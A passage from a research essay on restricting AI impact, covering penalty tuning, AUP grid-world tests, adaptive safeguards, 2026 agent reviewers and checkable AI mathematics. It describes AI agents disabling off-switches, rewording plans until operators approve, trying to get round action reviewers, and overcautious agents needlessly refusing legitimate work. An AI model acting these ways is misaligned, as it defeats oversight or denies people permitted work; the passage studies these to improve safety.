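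The AI could get a bad plan approved without lying. Suppose operators wrongly approve a bad plan 1% of the time, and the AI can reword the plan and resubmit it after each refusal. If the operators' mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve it within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting resubmissions would help, as would having someone other than the AI list the plan's effects, though another forecaster might miss effects that only the AI can foresee.

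Krakovna said on AXRP that she worries an impact measure could give designers a false sense of security, leading them to leave out other safeguards that would have worked better.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

None of these methods would be necessary if people could write down exactly what harm is. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this is impossible. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in an AI's rules. H(O) is the entropy of O, which measures in bits how uncertain the classification is. I(O; I) is the mutual information, the number of those bits that the rules supply. Young's theorem is

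I(O; I) < H(O)

In the proof, the true classification is external to the system, so it contains information that the rules lack. A perfect match would require the rules to determine the classification completely, which is impossible without that information.

But the first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Something external can still be fully described. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an accurate written record supplies that bit, even though the coin is not part of the record. Young needs to give a reason why harm can't be fully described in the same way.

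Perhaps the best reason to think wanted consequences can't be separated from unwanted ones is that people disagree about what harm means. Young describes a medical AI that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. It isn't clear which choice does less harm, so no set of rules will match everyone's view. This argument is convincing for hard cases like this one, but few people would disagree about the replicator. Young suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm, and acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions behind the proof.

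A restriction also doesn't need a complete definition of harm, because it can block every catastrophe by blocking some harmless plans too. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 equally likely plans are catastrophic. A cautious rule blocks 100 plans, including all 10 catastrophes, while a more precise rule blocks nine of the catastrophes and nothing else. Young proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where a higher ratio means a better aligned system. If O is whether a plan is catastrophic and I is whether the rule blocks it, the ratio is 0.42 for the cautious rule and 0.86 for the more precise one, so Young's measure gives a higher score to the rule that lets a catastrophe through.

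The cautious rule is incomplete but safe, because its only mistakes are blocking harmless plans. Its usefulness depends on whether it blocks the worldwide cure. Young's practical advice, to build AI that can operate safely when its rules are incomplete, doesn't depend on the theorem. The information bound of Marklund and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it applies to goals that are safe to maximise, not to rules for when to ask someone.

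### Evidence that would settle it

No one has yet produced a neutral rule that reliably separates good consequences from bad ones in new cases. Anyone who thinks such a rule is possible should be able to state it and then show that it sorts paints, cures and reactors correctly, without adjusting it after seeing the answers.

The opposite view would gain support from realistic pairs of plans that differ only in whether people want them. The plans in Shah's Go example differ only in this way, but the example relies on values that nobody holds. A self-spreading vaccine is more realistic. Releasing it could have the same medical effects in a country that voted for it as in one that voted against it, and most people would object only to the second release. A measure that took the votes into account would be using information about what people want. If many large benefits are like this, no neutral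 rule can permit them while blocking their unwanted counterparts.

Researchers could test how much human judgement is enough. They could train a measure on people's judgements about medical plans and then try it on plans for power grids, including some that another AI had designed to get past it. To test operator approval, they could hide a harmful effect in each of several hundred long plans and count how many the operators miss.

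## Is there a safe setting between doing nothing and catastrophe?

Even if an impact measure scores every catastrophe above every plan the designers want, they still have to choose the penalty strength μ. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe, because nobody knows how fast to lower μ. The agent might stay idle for a million small steps, and the next step might skip the safe settings and reach a dangerous one.

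Whether there are any safe settings to skip depends on the plans available. In this example, with invented numbers, the agent can do nothing, for a total of 0, or choose one of three plans:

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R |
|---|---|---|
| Small plan | 6 | 2 |
| Large beneficial plan | 9 | 20 |
| Catastrophe | 10 | 25 |

The small plan's total is 6 − 2μ, which is negative when μ is above 3, so the agent then does nothing. The catastrophe's total, 10 − 25μ, exceeds the small plan's when μ is below 4/23, or about 0.174. The large plan's total exceeds the small plan's only when μ is below 3/18, or about 0.167, and at those values the catastrophe has the highest total. As μ decreases, the agent therefore switches directly from the small plan to the catastrophe, and no value of μ makes it choose the large plan.

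This happens even though the separation condition holds. The large plan has an impact of 20 and the catastrophe 25, so a hard limit of 22 would make the agent choose the large plan. Separation is not enough for a penalty to work, because the agent's choice then depends on how much extra score each plan offers per unit of extra impact. Compared with the small plan, the large plan gains 3 points for 18 more units of impact, while the catastrophe gains 4 points for 23 more units, which is slightly more per unit.

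If the catastrophe's impact is 60 instead of 25, the large plan still overtakes the small one at about μ = 0.167, but the catastrophe doesn't overtake the large plan until μ falls below 1/40, or 0.025. The large plan wins everywhere between those values. The penalty now leaves more room for error than a hard limit, because the highest μ at which the large plan wins is almost seven times the lowest, while a hard limit has to lie between 20 and 60, a factor of three.

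There may also be no safe setting if, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared, the mere news of an AI's actions has a large impact. Suppose this news adds 100 to the impact of every plan in the table. The small plan then beats doing nothing only if μ is below 6/102, or about 0.059, while the catastrophe beats doing nothing once μ is below 10/125, or 0.08. As μ is lowered, the agent therefore goes directly from doing nothing to catastrophe.

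### Turner's answer

Turner thinks designers can loosen the penalty safely if they know that every catastrophe has much more impact than the plans they would be happy with. They don't need to list all the plans or estimate how attractive each catastrophe is to the agent.

Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1, and the designers would be satisfied with any harmless plan that scores at least 0.6. They know of a plan that scores 0.9 with an impact of at most I, and they know that every catastrophe has an impact of at least L. The argument then has three steps:

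1. A catastrophe's total is at most 1 − μL. As long as μ is above 1/L, this is negative, so the agent would rather do nothing.
2. The good plan's total is at least 0.9 − μI. Once μ is below 0.3/I, this is more than 0.6, so the good plan beats every plan that scores less than 0.6.
3. Between these two values of μ, the agent must choose a plan that scores at least 0.6 and isn't a catastrophe.

If L is 10 times I, the upper end of this range is three times the lower end, so designers who halve μ at each step can't skip it. Even if they start with μ a billion times too high, they reach the range in about 30 steps, and they can stop as soon as the agent does something satisfactory.

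They also need a safe starting point. Turner suggests first allowing the agent about as much impact as making one paperclip, then raising the allowance by the same amount each time. This takes many more steps than halving but depends less on the ratio being right.

One reader worried about a plan with an enormous impact and an even larger task score. Turner answered that scores cannot exceed 1. The first step of the argument depends on this limit, and Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to be bounded for the same reason.

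This is a good answer to the worry about a million idle steps, provided that the ratio is right. Turner accepts that designers would have to estimate the ratio informally, but thinks it is at least the right thing to reason about. The result is more practical than Goldilocks' Law, which proves that a helpful amount of optimisation pressure exists but doesn't show designers how to find it. However, the result assumes an impact measure that widely separates catastrophes from good plans, and Shah, Christiano and others doubt that any such measure exists.

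### The first useful plan and the largest one

The ratio argument works much better for small benefits than for large ones. In the first table, the catastrophe has 12.5 times the impact of the small plan. If the designers would be satisfied with a score between 3 and 6 out of 10, the argument guarantees that every μ between 0.4 and 1.5 is safe and useful.

If only the large plan would satisfy them, the ratio is 25 to 20, or 1.25. The argument requires a ratio above about 3.3 here, because the large plan scores only 3 points out of 10 more than the small one. Raising the catastrophe's impact to 60 makes the ratio 3, which is still slightly too low, even though the large plan wins at some settings. The guarantee is conservative and applies only if the catastrophe's impact is above about 67.

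To reach the large plan, the designers also have to keep loosening the penalty long after the agent has become useful. Turner proved that as μ falls, each switch to a plan with more impact gains the agent less extra score per unit of extra impact than the previous switch did. In the example, the agent switches to the small plan at μ = 3 and to the large one at μ = 0.167, so designers who want the large plan must make the penalty 18 times weaker than the small plan requires.

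The agent's behaviour gives a team no warning as they lower μ. When the catastrophe has an impact of 25, the agent carries out the same small plan at μ = 2.9 and at μ = 0.18, just before it switches to the catastrophe. A team that saw only good results might reasonably conclude that they could safely lower μ much further.

For the cancer plans, the argument could justify a setting that permits the small trial, but not one that permits the worldwide cure, unless every catastrophe had several times the cure's impact. A rescue from a likely extinction can have more impact than a catastrophe, and in that case lowering μ carefully does not help.

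### Early tests of the dial

Researchers have varied μ in small simulated worlds. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP, Turner's penalty on changes in an agent's power, in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In most of these worlds, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and the researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect without telling the agent.

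The agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, and μ was 0.67. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world avoided all five side effects. An agent without a penalty trapped the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch.

Turner and colleagues then tried many values of μ with a version of the agent that learned by trial and error. When μ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ended the game, and the agent could then achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the impact score R for that move was 1. The agent's total for the move was therefore 1 − μ, which is negative when μ is above 1. When μ was very small, the agent trapped the crate again.

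There was a comfortable range between these extremes, and Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could lower μ until the agent worked well. But the learning agent left its off-switch alone only when μ was above 1, and any μ low enough to let it reach the goal in the other worlds also let it disable the switch, so no single setting worked in all five. The planning version solved this by forecasting further ahead, which suggests that a better measure can restore a safe range that a badly designed one removes.

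*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a harder test called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die on a grid. The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The worlds also contained fragile green patterns unrelated to its task. The paper measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

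These worlds have billions of possible states, so learning many auxiliary goals would have taken too long. The agent used just one. It explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number, and this number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while μ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (Two of the four tasks had different schedules.)

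| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, the penalty improved the reward on two tasks, even though it is meant to restrain the agent. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning. They accept that a perfect agent may have to give up some reward to avoid side effects, but this may not apply to an agent that is still learning.

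A simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, protected the green cells better on two of the tasks. But when new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty usually wandered and earned nothing.

The AUP agent became more cautious when μ was raised to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. As in the grid worlds, though, there was a range of lower values at which it was still useful. However, nothing in SafeLife corresponds to the worldwide cure, because building a grey pattern never requires the agent to change much else. The tests show that AUP can permit small tasks while reducing unrelated damage, but not whether any μ permits a large benefit and blocks a catastrophe of similar size.

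### Adjusting μ after each loss

If nobody can work out the right μ in advance, the system could adjust it as it runs. Overman and Bayati published a method for this in May 2026. At each step, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a task score. One action is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or making a minimal change. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default.

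The system takes the action with the highest task score minus μ times the penalty. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates μ:

new μ = old μ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, for example, each harmful action, with a loss of 1, raises μ by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so μ stays level when one action in 20 does harm, which is the 5% target.

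Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps,

average loss ≤ α + (M/η + 1)/T

where M is how far μ would have to rise from its starting value before the system always chose the default. Suppose M is 3 and η is 0.3. The average loss can then exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps, but by only about 1 point after 1,000. The bound holds even if someone deliberately chooses the hardest possible sequence of situations. It does require that the default never causes any loss, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that the system finds out about each loss. A short delay in reporting losses weakens the bound only a little.

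How useful the system remains depends on how well the overseers notice harmful actions. Suppose a harmful action can beat the default by at most 1 point of task score. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a μ of 2 is enough to block them all. If the overseers barely notice some of them, so that the penalty is only 0.01, μ has to rise to 100. At that level, the system also blocks a good action with a penalty of 0.05 unless it beats the default by more than 5 points.

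### Two tests with very different costs

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems with tests that check whether a patch solves them. For each problem, an AI agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The cautious default was the patch written with the least effort. About half the time, the researchers told the agent to include a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten weaker AI overseers, who each saw only a few of the project's files, then reviewed every patch.

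| Setting | Problems solved | Harmful patches used |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 12.0% | 0% |
| 1% target | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| 15% target | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Unrestricted | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The method controlled harm well but removed most of the agent's advantage over the default. The unrestricted agent solved 17 percentage points more problems than the default did, but only 2.3 points more under the 5% target.

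The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which human annotators have labelled choices that involve stealing, lying and other ethical violations. The default was the choice with the fewest violations, and five AI overseers each watched for a different kind of wrongdoing. These are the results for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, averaged over ten runs:

| Setting | Reward | Avoidable violations |
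|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 35.0 | 0% |
| 5% target | 39.5 | 6.2% |
| 10% target | 49.0 | 10.9% |
| 15% target | 55.5 | 12.7% |
| Unrestricted | 54.0 | 21.5% |

With a 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations and earned slightly more reward, though the gain is well within the variation between runs. Overman and Bayati suggest that in this game, behaving ethically often leads to high rewards anyway.

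The restriction probably sacrificed less performance in the game partly because many violations there presumably gain the player nothing, so the agent can avoid them without losing anything. In the software test, the researchers deliberately tied harm to usefulness by putting the flaw in the most thorough patch.

But the two targets also differ in strictness. The 5% target in the software test removed about nine tenths of the harm, while the 15% target in the game removed only about two fifths. When the targets are similarly strict, the two tests seem to lose similar shares of the benefit. The 5% target in the game cut violations to 29% of the unrestricted level and kept 24% of the extra reward. The 15% target in the software test cut harmful patches to 25% of the unrestricted level and kept 28% of the extra problems solved. This comparison is rough because the game had only ten runs, but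 it suggests that the first reductions in harm may sacrifice little of the benefit and later ones much more.

The overseers' mistakes also account for some of the lost performance. Nearly half of the thorough patches were clean. A perfect reviewer that used all of these and chose the default otherwise would solve roughly 20% of the problems with no harmful patches, assuming the flaws made no difference to whether a patch passed its tests. The actual method solved that many only when it let through harmful patches on 21% of the problems. The penalty also counts differences in both directions, so a thorough patch loses points if the overseers think it is much better than the default.

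### One loss that nobody can repair

A limit on average losses makes sense for software flaws, because people can usually repair the damage, but it gives little protection against a catastrophe. A 5% target permits about 50 harmful actions in every 1,000, and one of these could be the release of the replicator.

The method also needs losses to occur before it can learn from them. Suppose the only loss that counts is a catastrophe, and the designers set α to one in a million. Each safe step still lowers μ slightly, so the restriction keeps loosening until the penalty is gone or the first catastrophe happens. It tightens only after a catastrophe. Setting α to zero stops the loosening, but then the system can't find a more useful setting than the one it started with. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend using it alongside separate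 checks on each action.

The same problem affects most of the theory of how machines learn from experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that ordinary learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works. These algorithms are guaranteed to bring the average loss from mistakes per step toward zero. An algorithm can meet this standard and still keep making mistakes, as long as they become rarer, and the standard doesn't limit how bad a single mistake can be.

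Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the payoffs from each step instead of adding them. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe during that step, so the product is the probability of avoiding it altogether. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, its average payoff is 99.9%, but the product is about 37%. If one step is certain to cause a catastrophe and the other 999 are perfectly safe, the average is still 99.9%, but the product is zero.

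The paper studies an agent that can learn about payoffs only by asking a mentor what to do. Its first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. An action that nobody has tried might be wonderful or disastrous, and the agent can't find out by trying it.

The second theorem gives a more hopeful result under two assumptions. An action the mentor considers right in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough to learn. An algorithm can then ask for help less and less often, while the total risk it adds beyond the mentor's goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

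*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 paper that uses the same model, stresses that this total has to be smaller when the whole run is longer, rather than shrink as the run goes on. Irreversible damage never goes down, so this effectively requires an agent that will run for longer to be more careful from the start. A system that begins with a loose μ and tightens it after each loss is instead least careful at the start.

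This guarantee is much better suited to preventing catastrophes, but it covers only safety relative to the mentor. It would not help with a cure that no mentor knows how to judge, and it doesn't cover how much useful work the agent does.

### What safeguards cost working agents in 2026

By 2026, AI agents were doing enough real work for researchers to measure how much of it safeguards prevent. Most of these safeguards block particular actions or use another model to check whether an action looks acceptable, rather than using an impact score. They still involve the same tradeoff between blocking too much and blocking too little.

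Exact rules are the least burdensome safeguards. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added checks around the tools used by agents that handled airline bookings, controlled a car's systems and managed medical records. One check blocks the cancellation of a flight that has already departed. The agents could not break the rules that these checks enforced. Without the checks, they broke at least one of those rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their instructions contained the rules.

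The agents also completed slightly more tasks. With GPT-5, the share completed rose from 68% to 70% for the airline, from 59% to 72% for the car and from 59% to 67% for medical records. The airline's improvement could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that learned why its action had failed could try something else.

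So a safeguard doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But safeguards work best when designers can state exactly what the agent must not do, which is much easier for an agent working for an airline than for one that might invent something new. Even in these narrow jobs, exact rules could enforce only 74% of the requirements. The rest called for judgement, such as deciding whether a customer had really asked for compensation.

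Safeguards that rely on the agent's judgement can have greater drawbacks. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 conditional rules, which the agent read before acting. They then ran 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task combined legitimate work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

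| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something improper | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent finished it, handled the trap and did nothing improper | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the rise in needless refusals was too large for that. The agent often recognised the trap and then abandoned the rest of the task. Even so, Dai and Wang found that most of the improvement did not come from refusing more. In 100 of the 129 runs where the rules prevented something improper, the agent lost no legitimate work.

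Where a safeguard intervenes also matters. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that checks on agents' actions prevented 92.9% of unsafe actions, up from 89.4%, while the agents completed 34% to 38% of their tasks throughout. In another experiment, intervening in the text of models' answers reduced their usefulness by 22.3%.

Training can improve safety and usefulness together, but it can also push a model towards doing nothing. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labelled each tool by whether it only reads information, makes a change people can correct, or does something irreversible. Before training, a small model took 94 irreversible actions without permission in 498 office tasks and completed 53% of them. After training on correct examples, it took no such actions and completed 99% of the tasks.

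However, some widely used public training data also contained stock refusals, in which a model says it has no suitable tool. The model learned to refuse when it should have acted, and its score on one part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4. This problem did not show up on the office tasks. Removing the refusals from the data brought the score back up to 84.8.

AI companies face the same choice in their products. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which other models approve or block actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to gu-log (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's figures, the first stage of this check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The full system wrongly blocked only 0.4%, but it missed 17% of overeager actions in a small set of 52 examples, up from 6.6% for the first stage. Anthropic made the tool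 more useful by accepting more misses, much as a designer does by lowering μ.

Even a 0.4% error rate adds up in long tasks. If an agent takes 200 legitimate actions and the errors are independent, there is about a 55% chance that the system blocks at least one of them. This matters less if the agent can find another way. OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Claw Times reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed its permission, and that after a refusal Codex found a safer route more than half the time. OpenAI stops Codex after repeated refusals in case it is trying to get round the reviewer.

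These figures come mostly from ordinary work, where few legitimate actions look dangerous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that test, auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. A worldwide cancer cure would probably involve many borderline actions, such as releasing a new organism or taking over a factory's production schedule. The 0.4% measured on routine coding is therefore likely to understate how often a safeguard would wrongly block legitimate actions in that work.

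## Can advice and checked answers carry large benefits safely?

An AI that only answers questions does not itself release an organism or take over a factory. People would have to do those things after reading its answer. Kosoy suggested that one such system, an AI that only does mathematics, could replace Alice and Bob.

How safely an AI that only gives answers could deliver large benefits depends on the kind of answer. A computer can check a formal proof line by line and catch any false step, regardless of who wrote it or why. But it can't check a recipe for a cancer drug this way, because the drug's value depends on its effects in people's bodies over many years and on how people use it.

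### Answers a machine can check

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a rule can be reversed near every point, then a rule of the same kind reverses it everywhere. In July 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full:

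F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A short calculation shows that F meets the conjecture's condition, because its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how F stretches space near a point) equals −2 everywhere. But F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm in a few minutes that the three points land together. Finding F was much harder, because 1,299 other coefficients had to cancel out for the determinant to be constant. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a rule.

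In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. They then extended the result to every number of dimensions above three.

A reliable checker removes much of the danger of searching hard. In the example with three answers, a thorough search did badly because it found an error in the score. A proof checker has very few errors to find, so a more powerful search mostly produces more correct proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested this on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best agent solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, in which a language model wrote proofs and the proof checker Lean tested them, solved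 the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. The failed attempts on the other 344 problems wasted some money but did not mislead anyone.

Checking also works for proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic had its model Claude write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean, and two independent checkers accepted it.

A text that long could easily hide a message or harmful code. But people can give it to the checker and keep only the verdict, a single "yes". An AI can do very little manipulation through one bit, particularly when it can't get a "yes" for a false proof. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, though, and for that they have to read the proof.

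Checking a proof also doesn't show whether people asked for the right theorem. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that formal proofs are very sensitive to how the statement is worded, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert. Suppose a hospital wants a proof that the software in a drug pump never gives an overdose. If the formal statement limits each injection but not the daily total, a pump with a valid proof could still give a fatal overdose. The goal is again badly specified, although a statement of a few lines is easier to inspect than an agent's behaviour.

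### How much a text can change

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a different grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most experts believed this for nearly 80 years. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

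The proof replaces Erdős's grid with structures from a distant part of number theory. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper written with Alon and seven other mathematicians, Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the proof. To find it, someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a claim that Erdős believed, think the old construction was worth generalising, and know the right theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions.

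A quantiliser that imitated mathematicians would therefore have been very unlikely to produce this proof, and the agent in *Golden Handcuffs* might have handed over to a mentor. But people can accept a proof that no human would have thought of, because they can check that it is correct without trusting its source. This improves on the other restrictions, but only for questions whose answers people can check.

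More results followed in December. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two papers on class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. One proves that, for one family of number systems, a particular part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2, as mathematicians predicted in the 1980s. The other implies that the size of the class group is divisible by three in a positive proportion of a wider family. Google DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean.

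These texts had large effects on mathematics. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the unit distance problem many times, wrote that its solution convinced him that "it is hard to overestimate" how much AI could change the field. The effects elsewhere have been small so far. Nobody's health depends on the unit distance problem, so the results are better evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve by writing than of benefits on the scale of a cancer cure.

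### What the mathematical systems had access to

None of this work shows that a confined AI can do the same. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company says the model was general-purpose, and was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the write-up. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether the model could use the internet or run code. Ramos and colleagues credit the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question about the Jacobian conjecture, but they don't describe Fable's tools either.

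Other systems clearly had more freedom than a sealed box would allow. In another 2026 project, Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis over two sessions in Claude Code, which can run programs. An employee who was not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to Claude. DeepMind's December theorems came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

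The best evidence for a more confined system concerns easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, an earlier DeepMind agent, scored 95.1% without internet access on a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. So a system can do difficult mathematics offline, but people had already solved these problems.

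These agents were therefore not low-impact. Their final output happened to be text, but some of them could have affected the world in other ways while producing it. Anyone who wants to rely on confinement would need to reproduce the research results with a system that has no network connection and can send out only a proof.

### Correct answers that people withhold

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that people believe nobody can solve quickly. A fast method for solving one of these problems is an answer much like a proof, and can be even easier to check.

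*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two such methods. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved the known attacks on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES improvement is harder to confirm. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

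The companies treated a later discovery very differently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but they moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The US government's newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses.

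A method for breaking a cipher is more dangerous when it can be checked. A wrong method does little harm, but a thief who runs a correct one can see that it works.

The discovery could still do a lot of good. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories would probably find them anyway. The AI will have helped to prevent a disaster if everyone replaces the weak cryptography before a criminal works out the method, but if the method leaks first, the discovery may cause one.

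An impact measure does little to distinguish a wave of thefts from a worldwide replacement of cryptography when the same answer could lead to either. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for messages, the answer scores zero no matter who receives it. A measure that includes forecasts of what people will do with the answer gives both outcomes a high score. Whether the answer is safe depends mostly on who gets it and when.

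### Advice that both sides can read

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether an AI could avoid this problem by choosing its words well. They first asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what to look out for, it gave a list. A bully could ask the second question too, but perhaps a cleverer answer would help only the victim.

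Their model has a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each has limited computing power, and the attacker can solve any problem that the defender can. The adviser has no such limits, but it can't tell who is asking. Theorem 2 says that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy.
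2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out the attacker's own best strategy.
3. Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to understand it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A company can guard either its database or its website. A successful attack does 3 units of damage on the database and 1 on the website, and an attack on a guarded target does none. The AI chooses its recommendation at random, recommending the database three quarters of the time and the website the rest. An attack on the database then does 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 units of damage on average, and an attack on the website does 1 × 3/4 = 0.75.

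The attacker reads this advice too. Since both targets are equally attractive, the attacker should mix them so that the company can't gain by changing how it guards them. If q is the chance of attacking the database, then 3q = 1 − q, so q is a quarter. With thousands of targets, the hard part is finding out which ones matter. The defender's best strategy reveals them, so the attacker only has to solve some linear equations to find the right mix.

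The games in Theorem 2 are not very hard for an ordinary computer. The players struggle only because the theorem limits them to problems that can be split efficiently among many processors, and assumes that these games cannot be. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game that contains a harder puzzle. The defender has resources of different strengths to divide between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether the total strength can be split exactly equally. Nobody knows a fast way to find this out in general. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal split whenever there is one, so publishing that strategy shows the attacker whether one exists.

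The theorem is less discouraging than its title suggests because, in a zero-sum game, the defender's best strategy limits its average loss whatever the attacker knows. The company in the example loses at most 0.75 on average, even to an attacker who has read all the advice. Public advice could still leave the defender worse off than if the attacker had played badly, because it helps the attacker play well.

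### When sharing part of the truth works better

In some games, public advice doesn't help the defender. Suppose a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. With no advice, each player can expect 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the attacker guesses correctly half the time, so the defender gets 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and averages 3/4. If the AI tells both players, both find the treasure and each gets 1/2, the same as they could expect with no advice.

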